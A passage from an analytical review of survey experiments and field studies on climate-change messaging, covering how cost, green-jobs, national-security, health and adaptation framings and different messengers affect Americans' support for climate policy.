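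Opponents of the Green New Deal often talked about its price, so cost could be another reason for its decline. *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal* (Benegal and Green, 2022) reports an experiment that described six climate policies to 2,008 Americans in March and April 2019. Democrats endorsed four of them, including a guaranteed green job for any adult who couldn't find full-time work, and Republicans endorsed the other two. Each description included a criticism from the opposing party. Participants saw either no cost estimate or a low, medium or high one.

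Cost hardly affected support for the green jobs guarantee. Support was 49 percent among people who saw no cost, and 46, 44 and 48 percent among those who saw a low, medium or high cost, differences small enough to be chance. The medium cost reduced support among Republicans by 11 points, but the high cost had no significant effect on them. Of the 36 such comparisons Benegal and Green made within the two parties, two were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

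The gap between the parties was much larger, with 66 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans supporting the guarantee. Benegal and Green conclude that partisan cues outweigh costs. Their experiment supports that only indirectly, because each policy always had the same party behind it. Republicans may have disliked the job guarantee itself rather than its sponsors. The carbon tax result is stronger evidence. Democrats preferred packages with a carbon tax in the experiment by Bergquist and colleagues, but in Benegal and Green's, only 39 percent of Democrats supported a carbon tax that Republicans had proposed and Democrats had criticised, compared with 53 percent of Republicans.

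Cost may have mattered so little here, and so much to the people who chose between packages, because the two studies presented it differently. Benegal and Green mostly gave the total cost of a programme, and they point out that people struggle to interpret such large numbers. In the other study, people saw what they would pay each month and could compare two prices side by side. An opponent who can say what a green jobs plan would add to a household's monthly bill is therefore likely to reduce support for it more than one who quotes a national total.

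### Whether people believe the jobs will come

The British voters in Lockwood's study doubted that new jobs would stay in the country. Gazmararian and Tingley (2022) argue in *Embedded Liberalism from the Ground Up* that similar doubts help explain why communities that depend on fossil fuels resist climate policy even when governments offer help. Residents have to judge whether a new industry will hire local workers, pay them well and stay. They also have to judge whether the government will keep its promises after it closes the old industry, when residents have less power to enforce them.

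People have grounds to doubt promises of clean energy jobs. Gazmararian and Tingley cite an estimate that only 14 percent of the jobs building wind farms in North Dakota went to local people. The developer of a solar project in a coal county said that all but a dozen of its jobs would last only 12 to 18 months. The federal tax credit for wind power has expired three times since the 1990s, and the industry shrank each time.

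Gazmararian and Tingley surveyed about 3,100 people across the country and 3,300 in four regions with ties to fossil fuels: New Mexico, the industrial Midwest, the Gulf Coast, and south-west Pennsylvania and its surroundings. In the national samples, people were fairly optimistic that wind and solar firms would grow, but less confident that the jobs would last or go to local workers.

People on the Gulf Coast and around south-west Pennsylvania were the most pessimistic about the growth of green industries, especially in rural areas. In both regions and in the industrial Midwest, people were also less likely than the average American to think federal investment in green industry would employ locals. A national poll can therefore make a promise of green jobs look more convincing than it is in the places that stand to lose most from climate policy.

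The researchers also asked 249 people at county fairs in parts of Appalachia that produce coal and gas how long renewable energy jobs would last if they came to the area. Many Republicans and many Democrats thought the jobs wouldn't last. It made no difference whether the question attributed the promise of jobs to politicians or to power companies, which suggests that changing the messenger may not be enough where people doubt the promise itself.

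A better-designed programme might help. Gazmararian and Tingley tested versions of a plan to create renewable energy jobs in struggling counties through tax credits on a national sample of about 1,100 people. People preferred credits that no one could reverse, and were most wary of those that a president or governor could cancel. Weak support from one or both parties reduced the plan's appeal more than any other feature. The size and duration of the credits mattered less.

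People seem to have treated bipartisan support partly as a sign that the programme would survive the next election. If so, a party label can reduce support both by leading that party's opponents to reject the plan and by giving everyone a reason to expect a later government to cancel it.

Another experiment offered people training for wind and solar jobs, with a living allowance and an interest-free loan for tuition. In one version, trainees wouldn't have to repay the loan if there were too few jobs for them after five years, so the government would lose money by abandoning the industry. More people said they would enrol on those terms. When the loans also made up a larger share of the state budget, people expected about 5 percentage points more trainees to find work than with an ordinary loan and a smaller budget. Even so, 58 percent of participants thought the government was likely to cut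 or end its investment within ten years.

The researchers also asked people to imagine a pollution rule that would cause layoffs at the main employer where they worked, with the government offering retraining and local grants as compensation. Support was 69 percent overall and 51 percent among Republicans, and it was higher when the aid had strong bipartisan backing or a future Congress couldn't reverse it. The researchers justified the rule by harm to human health and didn't mention climate change, so the result may not carry over fully to a climate law.

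All three experiments used the national sample, not the regional ones, so they don't show that these safeguards would convince a coal worker in Pennsylvania. The strongest safeguard is also unrealistic, because one Congress can generally undo what another has done, as the 2025 repeal of support for clean energy showed.

### When jobs persuade

The jobs argument is most likely to persuade people when it describes a specific programme, when they have reason to believe that the jobs will come to them and last, and when it isn't linked to a political party. None of the experiments here tested all of these conditions together. The evidence that specific programmes help comes from a national sample, while the evidence that party labels hurt comes from rural westerners.

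The conditions also conflict in practice. A job guarantee needs a law with sponsors, and by the time most people have heard of it, they probably know which party is behind it. Support from both parties would make the guarantee look less partisan and ease doubts about whether the programme will last, but it may require a weaker climate policy, just as the Apollo Alliance went without the carbon caps that its members wouldn't accept.

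Local doubts can also shift policy away from cutting emissions. Gazmararian and Tingley recommend creating lasting, well-paid jobs in these regions whether or not the jobs are green. A new hospital might reassure a coal town more than a wind farm would, and make a mine closure easier to accept. But the hospital does nothing to cut emissions unless the climate policy it was meant to make acceptable also passes.

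## Survey experiments on the national security argument

Campaigners turned to national security partly because conservatives trust the military. In an undergraduate thesis at Indiana University, *Speaking through security or health?*, Eitel cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 92 percent of Republicans expressed confidence in the military, compared with 73 percent of Democrats. A warning that climate change threatens the country, ideally from a member of the military, might therefore reach people who ignore environmental groups.

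Experiments give this idea mixed support. In some, conservatives became more likely to accept that humans cause climate change or that it threatens national security. In others, they came to see climate policy as less important or supported it less. None of these experiments shows that a military messenger makes conservatives more willing to back climate policy.

### Three arguments under one name

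Researchers use "national security" for several different arguments. One is that droughts and floods drive people from their homes and lead to fighting over land and water, which is roughly what the retired officers of 2007 meant by a "threat multiplier". Another is that climate change endangers the armed forces themselves. *A call to arms for climate change?* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) cites a projection that the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, which flooded about ten times a year in 2017, will flood 280 times a year by 2050. In March 2019, floodwater covered part of the only runway at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, home of the command that coordinates American nuclear weapons. The Apollo Alliance's promise of "Freedom from Mid-East oil" relied on a third argument, that importing energy makes a country vulnerable.

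People could accept any of these arguments and still not want to cut emissions. Someone worried about refugees might prefer tighter border controls, which may be why messages about migration lowered support for climate policy in Dasandi and colleagues' experiment. Someone worried about imported oil might prefer to drill more at home.

Earlier experiments on the security argument had produced inconsistent results, which Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, blamed on imprecise definitions. They divided the argument into global instability, localised threats and energy security, and compared the three in a survey experiment. The text on energy dependence had the strongest effect, which was positive among Republicans and negative among Democrats on both outcomes they measured.

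The energy argument narrows the gap between the parties, partly by reducing support among the people most likely to favor climate policy. Gainous and Merry recommend tailoring the argument to particular audiences. A campaign can do that in letters to Republican voters, but not in a speech on national television.

The Democrats' reaction surprised the researchers. One possible explanation is that Republican politicians have often used energy independence to argue for more drilling, so Democrats may have taken the phrase as a partisan cue. The text about energy independence also changed how strongly people's feelings about parties and candidates influenced their views on climate change, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, some of the Republicans who responded well may have had American oil and gas in mind.

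### Warnings about conflict and the armed forces

Singh and Swanson (2017) recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk in March 2015 for *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, and analysed 1,053 responses. A control group read nothing, while the others read a paragraph about the consequences of climate change for national security, human rights or the environment. Half of these readers also saw that the paragraph came from the Department of Defense, the United Nations refugee agency or the National Academy of Sciences.

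People in the control group rated the importance of climate policy at 7.14 out of 10 on average, and none of the texts raised that rating significantly. Republicans who read a text with its source named rated climate policy about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans who read nothing. The gap was largest for the environmental text from the National Academy of Sciences, so the lower ratings weren't specific to security arguments. The texts had no significant effect on where Republicans ranked climate change among six global issues.

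The security text may have weakened the case for climate policy because it ended with a promise that the Defense Department would adapt to a changing climate, limit the effects on its missions and continue to protect the country. It didn't mention cutting emissions. A reader who believed the promise had less reason to think that new climate policy was important. But Republicans reacted less strongly to the same words without a source, so the Defense Department's name seems to have mattered too. The department was part of the Obama administration in 2015, and Republicans may have read the text as a statement from a Democratic government.

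Singh and Swanson used a significance threshold of 10 percent, looser than the usual 5 percent. They compared each of six texts with the control group on two questions in six political groups, making 72 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results in that many comparisons.

Eitel found a similar split between the parties in late 2021. 1,080 Americans read an article about health, one about security, or no article, and then rated nine policies on a scale from −2 to 2. Republicans rated the policies 0.28 points lower after the health article than with no article, and 0.22 points lower after the security article, although the second difference was marginally significant. Democrats and independents gave higher ratings after the security article than after the health article, but those differences could be due to chance.

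The thesis is one small study, and its results may reflect the pandemic. About 45 percent of Republicans and independents in the sample had little or no confidence in public health officials. Eitel also adapted both articles from the December 2010 experiment in which the security text angered the most sceptical readers, so the two studies did not test independently written messages.

In the University of Washington dissertation *Framing and Source Credibility in American Political Discourse About Climate Change*, Calderwood (2021) coded 3,413 mentions of climate change by presidents and governors and found that their use of security and health arguments differed by party and by office. Voters may therefore associate an argument with one party before a researcher shows it to them.

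The dissertation also includes an experiment with 601 people that varied a governor's party (Republican or Democrat) and argument (security or health). If an argument has to suit the speaker or the audience, security should have worked better for one party's governor than the other's, or with one group of readers than another. Calderwood reports no such difference overall, but each combination of party and argument had at most about 150 people, too few to detect a modest one.

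### Whether a military messenger helps

*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) describes an experiment that varied both the speaker and the argument to separate their effects. In July 2018, 1,850 people on Mechanical Turk took part. Participants read an article about the effects of climate change on either security or the environment, with the argument attributed to military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, climate scientists or unnamed groups. The security text warned of migration and of disputes over land and water that could lead to war. Every version called for energy efficiency and renewable energy.

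Republicans who read the security text rated climate change as a greater threat to national security, by 0.47 points on a five-point scale, when the argument came from military leaders than when it had no named source. Their support for laws promoting efficiency and renewable energy was only 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.7.

The gain in the threat rating looks less impressive when compared with the results for the environmental text. The table shows Republicans' average answers, calculated from the published results.

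| Statement or policy (scale) | Security text, no named source | Security text, military leaders | Environmental text, no named source | Environmental text, military leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change threatens national security (1–5) | 2.09 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.61 |
| Support for laws promoting efficiency and renewables (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.76 | 4.92 |
| Human-caused climate change is a hoax (1–7) | 4.07 | 3.46 | 3.52 | 4.06 |

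When no source was named, Republicans who read the security text were less convinced of a security threat than those who read the environmental text. Attributing the security text to military leaders only raised its rating to about the environmental text's level. On average, fewer than 60 Republicans read each version, so the security text's low rating without a named source may be due to chance. If so, the comparison exaggerates the effect of naming military leaders.

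The last row is thin evidence for the plausible idea that Republicans trust generals on war but not on wildfires. Military leaders made them less likely to call climate change a hoax in the first case and more likely in the second. But Bolsen and colleagues marked 14 of their 56 comparisons among Republicans as significant, and about 11 would have passed their loosest threshold by chance. The higher threat rating is more credible than most of these results because they had predicted it.

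Democrats also rated climate change as more of a security threat when military leaders delivered the message, even when the text was about the environment. Readers may have inferred that climate change must be a security issue if generals are talking about it. People can draw that conclusion without wanting the government to do more about climate change.

Republican politicians may be better than military leaders at winning Republican support. Republicans who read the environmental text from Republican leaders supported the laws 0.51 points more than those who read it with no named source. This gain was larger than military leaders achieved with either text, though it was also within the margin of error. Climate scientists did worst with the security text. In the sample as a whole, people who read it from scientists supported the laws less than people who read it with no named source.

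Motta and colleagues used an ordinary soldier as the messenger instead of a general, partly because people might suspect senior officers of political ambitions. In May 2019 they showed each of 1,702 Americans one of five articles. Four were opinion pieces by either a soldier with ten years' service or a climate scientist, about either national security or environmental damage. The fifth, a history of baseball, was the control.

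Among the most conservative people, the predicted share who believed humans cause climate change was 16 percent after reading the baseball article and 38 percent after reading the soldier's article on security. The share who thought climate change was very or extremely dangerous rose from 19 to 31 percent. Motta and colleagues concluded that soldiers talking about security can persuade conservatives.

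They reported predicted percentages only for those two articles, but their statistical model also gives predictions for the other three.

| Article | Believe humans cause climate change | Think it very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist on security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on security | 38% | 31% |

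The soldier was almost exactly as persuasive as the scientist on the cause of climate change. The subject seems to have mattered slightly more than the speaker, and reading any article about climate change seems to have mattered most. The soldier may have been slightly better at convincing readers of the danger, but only when writing about security. Chance could plausibly explain all the differences between the four climate articles. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a climate article can influence strong conservatives than that a soldier has to be the one writing it.

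None of the articles changed conservatives' support for climate policies, such as limits on power-plant emissions and tougher fuel-efficiency standards. Motta and colleagues suggest this may be because the articles didn't propose any policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bolsen and colleagues' texts did call for renewable energy and efficiency, yet military leaders still didn't significantly raise support for laws promoting them.

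The Center for Climate & Security, a policy institute that works on climate change as a security risk, publicised the encouraging findings from the experiment with military leaders (Center for Climate & Security, 2019) and the one with the soldier (Center for Climate & Security, 2020). Campaigns could probably find real soldiers to make the case. In a January 2019 survey that Motta and colleagues describe, nearly two-thirds of service members expected climate change to cause military conflict over food and water, and more than three-quarters expected it to damage American bases.

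Payne, Gainous and Merry (2021), in *Do Source cues or frames matter?*, found the opposite. They varied whether a message came from the US military or the Environmental Protection Agency, and whether it described a threat to national security or to the economy. Messages from the military generally led to weaker belief that humans cause climate change, among both Democrats and Republicans. Messages from the agency had a more positive influence, although one might have expected conservatives to trust it less.

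### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement may come from how the experiments presented the military. Military sources did badly when they were institutions, either the Department of Defense or the US military, and better when they were a group of military leaders or one soldier. Republicans may trust people in uniform but see an official statement as the view of whoever runs the government. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different texts and measured different opinions, and none directly compared an institution with a soldier.

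The studies also differ in what they compare a security message with. Everyone in the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues read about climate change. If both texts had put Republicans off climate policy, as Eitel found with the health and security articles, support would have fallen in every group and the comparison between speakers wouldn't have shown it. Motta and colleagues could detect such a fall because they included the baseball article, but the soldier looked far more persuasive when compared with that article than with the scientist.

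Small samples would produce conflicting results even if every study used the same text and control group. If a security message really raised support by 3 points, some studies with fewer than 60 Republicans in each group would show a large gain and others a loss. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect, a study would need nearly 1,600 Republicans in each group, more than the total number of participants in most of these experiments.

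## Comparisons of several arguments, opposing messages and pooled results

Most experiments on health, jobs and security used their own texts, questions and participants, so campaigners can't compare the results to see which argument works best. A few studies have tested several arguments together, added an opposing message, or combined the results of earlier experiments. Overall, they found small effects and no new argument that reliably works better than the conventional one.

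### New arguments against the conventional one

*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, by Bernauer and McGrath, directly compared four arguments. In two experiments, a total of 1,664 Americans read a text that justified climate policy as a way to reduce climate risk, help the economy, strengthen communities or improve health. They then answered questions about their support for government policies, their plans to cut their own emissions, and their willingness to get involved as citizens.

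None of the alternatives did significantly better than the climate-risk text on any of the three measures, even among people who doubted that climate change was a serious problem. In the first experiment, some of the estimated effects on policy support in this group were negative and fairly large, though chance could explain them. Bernauer and McGrath had taken much of their wording from a 2012 experiment by Bain and colleagues, which had suggested that such arguments could work on sceptics, so the new result casts doubt on the earlier one. Many of the doubters supported government climate policy anyway, which suggests that a campaign doesn't always have to change people's minds about the problem first.

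Bernauer and McGrath partly attribute the result to pretreatment, meaning that Americans had already heard many competing claims about climate policy. Americans also tend to choose news and friends that suit their existing views. Another paragraph in a survey therefore adds little, except perhaps for people who know little about the subject or have no firm opinion.

Pretreatment can't be the whole explanation. If familiarity weakens an argument, the less familiar health text should have beaten the climate-risk text, but it didn't. Either the health argument was no longer new by then, or its novelty helped little. The results fit better with another part of the paper's explanation, that ideology, income and social norms shape people's views on climate policy and a short text can't change these influences.

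They advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification. Scientists and governments had spent decades building that argument, and an unproven alternative might take time, money and attention away from it. This is a point about priorities, since the experiments didn't show that the alternatives do harm. It applies more to a national campaign with one advertising budget than to a doctor who already talks to patients about asthma and could mention clean energy with almost no extra effort.

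Bernauer and McGrath accepted that they might have missed a real effect, and that other wordings, pictures or countries might give different results. Their sample was also fairly small for detecting an effect. Even with all 1,664 people divided evenly among the four texts, they would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Their composite scales were more precise, but they could still have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points.

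The multinational experiment with paired messages partly addresses the objection about wordings and countries. In October 2020, 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States each saw five pairs of messages and chose from each pair the one that made them more likely to support climate policy. The messages varied at random in theme (economy, environment, health or migration), in whether they described a threat or an opportunity, and in the place and date they mentioned.

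Environmental messages did better than average in all five countries, and health messages did better in every country except Germany, where the result was unclear. Economic messages made no clear difference anywhere, and migration messages did worse than average everywhere. The environmental theme is close to the argument that reframing was supposed to replace, so these results mostly support Bernauer and McGrath's advice, though they are more favorable to the health argument than the earlier experiments were.

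The exception was the quarter of American participants who were not concerned about climate change. Environmental messages put them off, while health and economic messages appealed to them. Advocates of reframing had predicted this result among the people they most wanted to reach. But the group had only about 375 people, and economic messages had no such advantage among unconcerned people in the five countries combined.

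Preferences about tone varied more from country to country than preferences about theme. People in China, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred messages about opportunity, Germans preferred messages about threat, and Indians showed no clear preference. The researchers suggest that German politicians and media have long stressed the danger, so a cheerful message may seem to play down the problem.

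As in the experiment with climate packages, people had to pick one option from each pair, so migration's poor score doesn't show that it turned anyone against climate policy. People were judging their own reactions, and they may not be good at predicting what would persuade them. The survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have made health seem more important than usual.

### When opponents reply

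Real campaigns usually compete with opposing messages. In early 2014, McCright and colleagues recruited 1,591 Americans through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them one of ten made-up news articles. All ten said that many scientists and policymakers wanted to cut emissions. Eight added about 300 words arguing that cuts would help the economy, national security or public health, or would fulfil the Christian duty to look after God's creation. Five of the ten ended with a 142-word summary of common arguments against climate science.

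The researchers first asked whether policies to cut emissions would bring the benefit each text described. The table shows how much higher each group rated those benefits, on a seven-point scale, than the group that read neither an added argument nor the denial message.

| Text | Benefit that people rated | Text alone | Text followed by denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic opportunity | National economy | +1.16 | +0.83 |
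| National security | National security | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| Public health | Public health | +0.36 | +0.21 (not significant) |
| Christian stewardship | Stewardship of God's creation | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.47 |

The economic and security texts made a clear difference, and most of it remained when readers also saw the denial message. The health text did much less, probably because readers needed less convincing. A rough calculation from the published model suggests that people who had read none of the arguments already rated the effect on public health at about 5 out of 7, and the effects on the economy and security at about 4. This fits poorly with the theory that health works because it is a new consideration. People in this sample may not have heard much about climate and health, but they seem to have found the connection obvious.

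The texts had much less effect on readers' more general views about climate change. The economic text raised support for cutting emissions, but the other three didn't. None of the four significantly strengthened belief in human-caused climate change, trust in climate science or awareness of the consequences. Readers of the security text accepted that climate policy would make the country safer, but they didn't become more favourable to it.

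The experiment also provides little support for matching arguments to audiences. The economic text worked about as well among households' main earners as it did in general, and the security text about as well among people from military families. The stewardship text had no effect on Christians. It persuaded non-religious readers only when the denial message came after it, a result McCright and colleagues suspect was a fluke.

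The denial message had a broader effect than any of the positive texts, and its effect depended on the reader's politics. The next table shows the changes calculated from the published model, on seven-point scales, for people at three points on the ideological spectrum.

| Opinion | Extremely conservative | Moderate | Extremely liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in human-caused climate change | −0.58 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
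| Trust in climate science | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.09 |
| Awareness of the consequences | −0.52 | −0.25 | +0.02 |
| Support for cutting emissions | −0.64 | −0.28 | +0.08 |

Conservatives had presumably heard these denial arguments many times, yet hearing them again still influenced them, which doesn't fit well with the idea that old arguments lose their power. McCright and colleagues think familiarity may even have helped. Perhaps the denial message worked as a partisan cue would, by reminding conservatives which side they were on rather than teaching them anything.

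The denial message also had the advantage of coming last, just before the questions. None of the articles answered it, so the experiment didn't measure how much of the damage a good reply could repair. McCright and colleagues mention one earlier experiment, by Aklin and Urpelainen, in which opposing messages undermined positive messages about clean energy, so the problem isn't limited to denial of the science.

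### Why pooled results disagree

Researchers can combine many small experiments in a meta-analysis. Because the experiments use different scales, they first convert each result into a common unit, usually written as *d*. This is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Suppose answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a message raises the average from 4.0 to 4.3. Then *d* is 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect. If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the message is more supportive than about 58 percent of people who didn't read it.

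Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, conclude that political framing as a whole has an effect, but a limited one. On climate change, Li and Su (2018), in *Message Framing and Climate Change Communication*, found an average effect of 0.17 compared with no frame, then separated the results by argument.

| Type of message | Comparisons | Average effect (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
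|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 4 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Environment and wildlife | 8 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Moral or religious | 9 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Local or national identity | 5 | 0.12 | No |
| Public health | 1 | 0.04 | No |

These averages seem to contradict the multinational experiment, in which health messages helped and economic messages made no difference. They also seem to contradict Chan and colleagues' count of studies, which favoured health messages. But the low figure for health comes from one experiment, and Li and Su say more research is needed.

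The figure for economic messages isn't much more reliable, because it comes from three studies with four comparisons, which involved 315, 72, 51 and 49 people. Li and Su also counted any message about money as "economic", including savings from solar panels and the cost of damage from climate change, so the average provides little evidence about green jobs. Even if the figure is right, economic messages did almost exactly as well as messages about the environment, so it gives campaigners no reason to switch to them.

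Security doesn't have its own row because Li and Su grouped security messages with messages about local effects and a region's share of emissions. We can't tell from that group's average whether talking about security works.

The analysis also left out any experiment that compared one frame only with another, which excludes much of the evidence that would help a campaigner choose between arguments. It doesn't include Bernauer and McGrath's experiments. The paper is also careless in places. For example, the number of studies is ten in the abstract but nine in the methods section.

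In *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024) found 121 experiments published between 2007 and June 2020. About 92 percent of them reported that a frame had a significant effect. The researchers decided against calculating an average effect because the experiments differed too much and data were available for too few of them.

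That success rate is hard to believe, given how often the larger experiments show little or no effect. Fesenfeld and colleagues asked the researchers behind the 121 papers about their unpublished results, and 63 replied. Fifty of them had found effects that weren't significant, 38 had tried to publish those results, and 24 had succeeded, usually by reporting them alongside significant ones. An average of published experiments, such as Li and Su's, is therefore probably too high.

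Fesenfeld and colleagues reanalysed ten American studies with published data that had reported that a message worked on one party and not the other. In nine of the ten, the party differences were no longer distinguishable from zero once they allowed the message's effect to vary with age, education, income and other traits.

This can happen when a message appeals to older people regardless of party. If Republicans in the sample are older on average, the message will seem to work better on Republicans. In Hardisty and colleagues' study of how people react to different descriptions of a cost, the new analysis found that reactions varied with age and that the reported difference between the parties did not hold up.

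The method they used shrinks small effects to zero, so it may have removed some real but modest party differences along with the false ones. The cause of a party difference also matters more to a researcher than to a campaigner. A message that works on Republicans because they are older still works on Republicans, though it may not work on younger ones. Bernauer also co-wrote the review, so it isn't an entirely independent check on his earlier doubts.

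In the one remaining study, Republicans were more likely to say the phenomenon was real when the question called it "climate change" rather than "global warming". The wording did not change Democrats' answers. But in a similar study of how concerned people were, the effect of the wording did not differ robustly by party.

### A large test of the most-cited messages

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running one large experiment and committing in advance to publish the result. Voelkel and colleagues did this in *A Registered Report Megastudy on the Persuasiveness of the Most-Cited Climate Messages*. In a registered report, a journal judges the plan before anyone knows the results, so it can't reject the study for finding no effect.

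Five smaller studies, involving 3,216 people, first repeated tests of three highly cited messaging strategies and found only limited evidence that they worked. The researchers then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed more than one of the attitudes that the researchers had said they would measure, by 1 to 4 percentage points. No message increased donations to environmental causes.

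These effects are in line with the better earlier evidence. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 4 points would be a *d* of 0.16, about Li and Su's overall average, and a gain of 1 point would be a *d* of 0.04. Many experiments on the health and security arguments were too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

The messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, which Voelkel and colleagues say is inconsistent with theories that predict different effects for targeted messages. Their experiment could have missed small party differences, because the ten message groups and the control group averaged about 1,200 people each, and fewer once the researchers separated them by party. But if some of the field's most-cited messages strongly appealed to one party and put off the other, a study of this size should have shown it.

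Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that a message about the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change did the most to convince people that the world had warmed over the past century. This message is close to the older approach that Nisbet thought had failed. But it seems to have done best on a question of fact, and someone can accept that the world has warmed without wanting to pay to stop it.

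Voelkel compares a short message to a session of physical therapy, which has to be repeated, rather than to surgery. It is reasonable to hope that repetition helps, but the published effects come from single messages, and the experiment doesn't show whether repeating them would add to those effects or make people stop listening. The team plans field tests of the best messages. Robb Willer, one of its leaders, told Reinhart and Pobis that he would be willing to conclude that messaging matters less than other work on climate change.

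The failure to increase donations matches the limits of framing that Amsalem and Zoizner's title implies, and the health experiments' results on advocacy. Donating costs money, unlike changing a survey answer. Campaigns for a climate law need at least some people to act on their agreement by writing to a politician, going to a meeting or voting on the issue.

### Leaving climate change out

If the word "climate" itself puts Republicans off, a campaign could talk about floods and fires instead. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, note that Republican Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Greg Abbott of Texas have funded large projects to protect their states from extreme weather without directly acknowledging a need to address climate change.

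Other politicians do the opposite and blame local disasters on climate change, hoping to make warming feel closer and more urgent. An experiment that Bayes and colleagues describe suggests that this can backfire. Chapman and Lickel (2016) told some people that drought had caused a famine, and told others that climate change had caused the drought. Sceptics who were told about climate change were less inclined to donate to the victims.

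In December 2024, Bayes and colleagues tested the idea on policy with 1,516 Republicans. Everyone answered questions about adapting to extreme weather, such as whether they supported stricter building codes, compulsory insurance for businesses in at-risk areas, and tax credits for people who protect their homes. For half of them, each question attributed the extreme weather to human-induced climate change. Everyone then answered the same questions about cutting emissions.

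| Average answer among Republicans (scale) | "Extreme weather" only | Weather blamed on climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that adaptation is needed (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.34 |
| Support for adaptation policies (1–7) | 4.59 | 4.23 |
| Likelihood of taking adaptation steps oneself (1–5) | 2.79 | 2.67 |
| Support for mitigation policies (1–7) | 4.18 | 4.17 |

Leaving climate change out of the questions raised support for adaptation policies by 0.36 points (*d* = 0.22). When the questions did mention it, support for these policies was hardly higher than support for cutting emissions. Most of the gain came from strong Republicans, whose support was 4.51 without the mention and 4.02 with it. Among weaker Republicans, the figures were 4.75 and 4.67, though the difference between the two groups' gains could be due to chance.

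The questions asked people to support adapting to weather that humans had helped to cause, which goes further than mentioning the word "climate". Someone who wanted stronger building codes but rejected that explanation had no good way to answer, and may have said no because of the explanation. A politician who mentioned climate change once in a speech about flood defences might therefore lose less support than these figures suggest.

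Republicans supported mitigation equally strongly a few minutes later, whichever version they had read. Leaving out climate change therefore made them neither more nor less willing to cut emissions. Bayes and colleagues recognise that a campaign about extreme weather alone could undermine efforts on mitigation. One survey can't test that, because any harm would come from politicians spending years building sea walls without talking about why the sea is rising.

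Dropping the reference to climate change could also reduce support among Democrats, though the evidence is mixed. In an earlier experiment with 1,558 Americans, Democrats were more willing to support policies to protect natural spaces, and to take part in adaptation with other people, when the questions said "climate change" instead of "extreme weather". But Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2026), in *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation*, added a second experiment that included Democrats, and the wording made no difference to them. Democrats did respond to the type of policy, supporting mitigation more strongly than adaptation, while Republicans preferred adaptation. A coalition that agreed to talk only about the weather would therefore still have to decide whether to cut emissions.

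## Field campaigns and opinion trends

People in a survey experiment read a message because a researcher gives it to them, but in ordinary life they can scroll past it, and the next thing they see may contradict it. In one advertising experiment, messages made for conservatives changed some beliefs even under those conditions. But national polls show little sign that Republicans have grown more concerned about climate change over the nearly two decades in which campaigners have argued from health, jobs and security.

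### A month of adverts for Republicans

In the summer of 2019, a team led by Matthew Goldberg of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication ran online adverts in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. They published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, the team randomly chose which ZIP codes in each district would get the adverts. For a month, selected people there saw videos on Facebook, YouTube and other sites, about seven each on average.

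The speakers were a retired Air Force general, an evangelical climate scientist, a former Republican congressman and the Republican president of a think tank. The company that placed the adverts used voter records and statistical models to find people who doubted climate change but did not firmly reject it. Etter-Krause (2021) explains this in *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism*, on the company's own site.

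The team surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards. Half of the second group had received the adverts.

| Belief, after the campaign | Republicans without adverts | Republicans with adverts | Democrats without adverts | Democrats with adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |

Republicans also became more likely to think that warming will harm future generations (41 percent with the adverts, 25 percent without). Etter-Krause reports that the importance they gave the issue rose by 11 points, their worry by 13 and their expectation of being harmed themselves by 12.

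These effects are much larger than the 1 to 4 points found in the megastudy of the most-cited messages. Repetition and the choice of undecided people may each explain some of the difference, and chance may also have exaggerated the gains. The second survey included 540 Republicans, so a comparison between two equal halves has a margin of error of about 8 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the team randomised ZIP codes instead of individuals and neighbours tend to resemble each other. The 7-point gain in the belief that warming is real could therefore be luck, but the 16-point gain on future generations is less likely to be.

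The researchers say that Republicans drove the overall result. But Democrats gained almost as much on the two questions in the table, and the gap between the parties narrowed by only a point on each. Adverts designed for one party seem to have worked on both, as most messages did in the megastudy.

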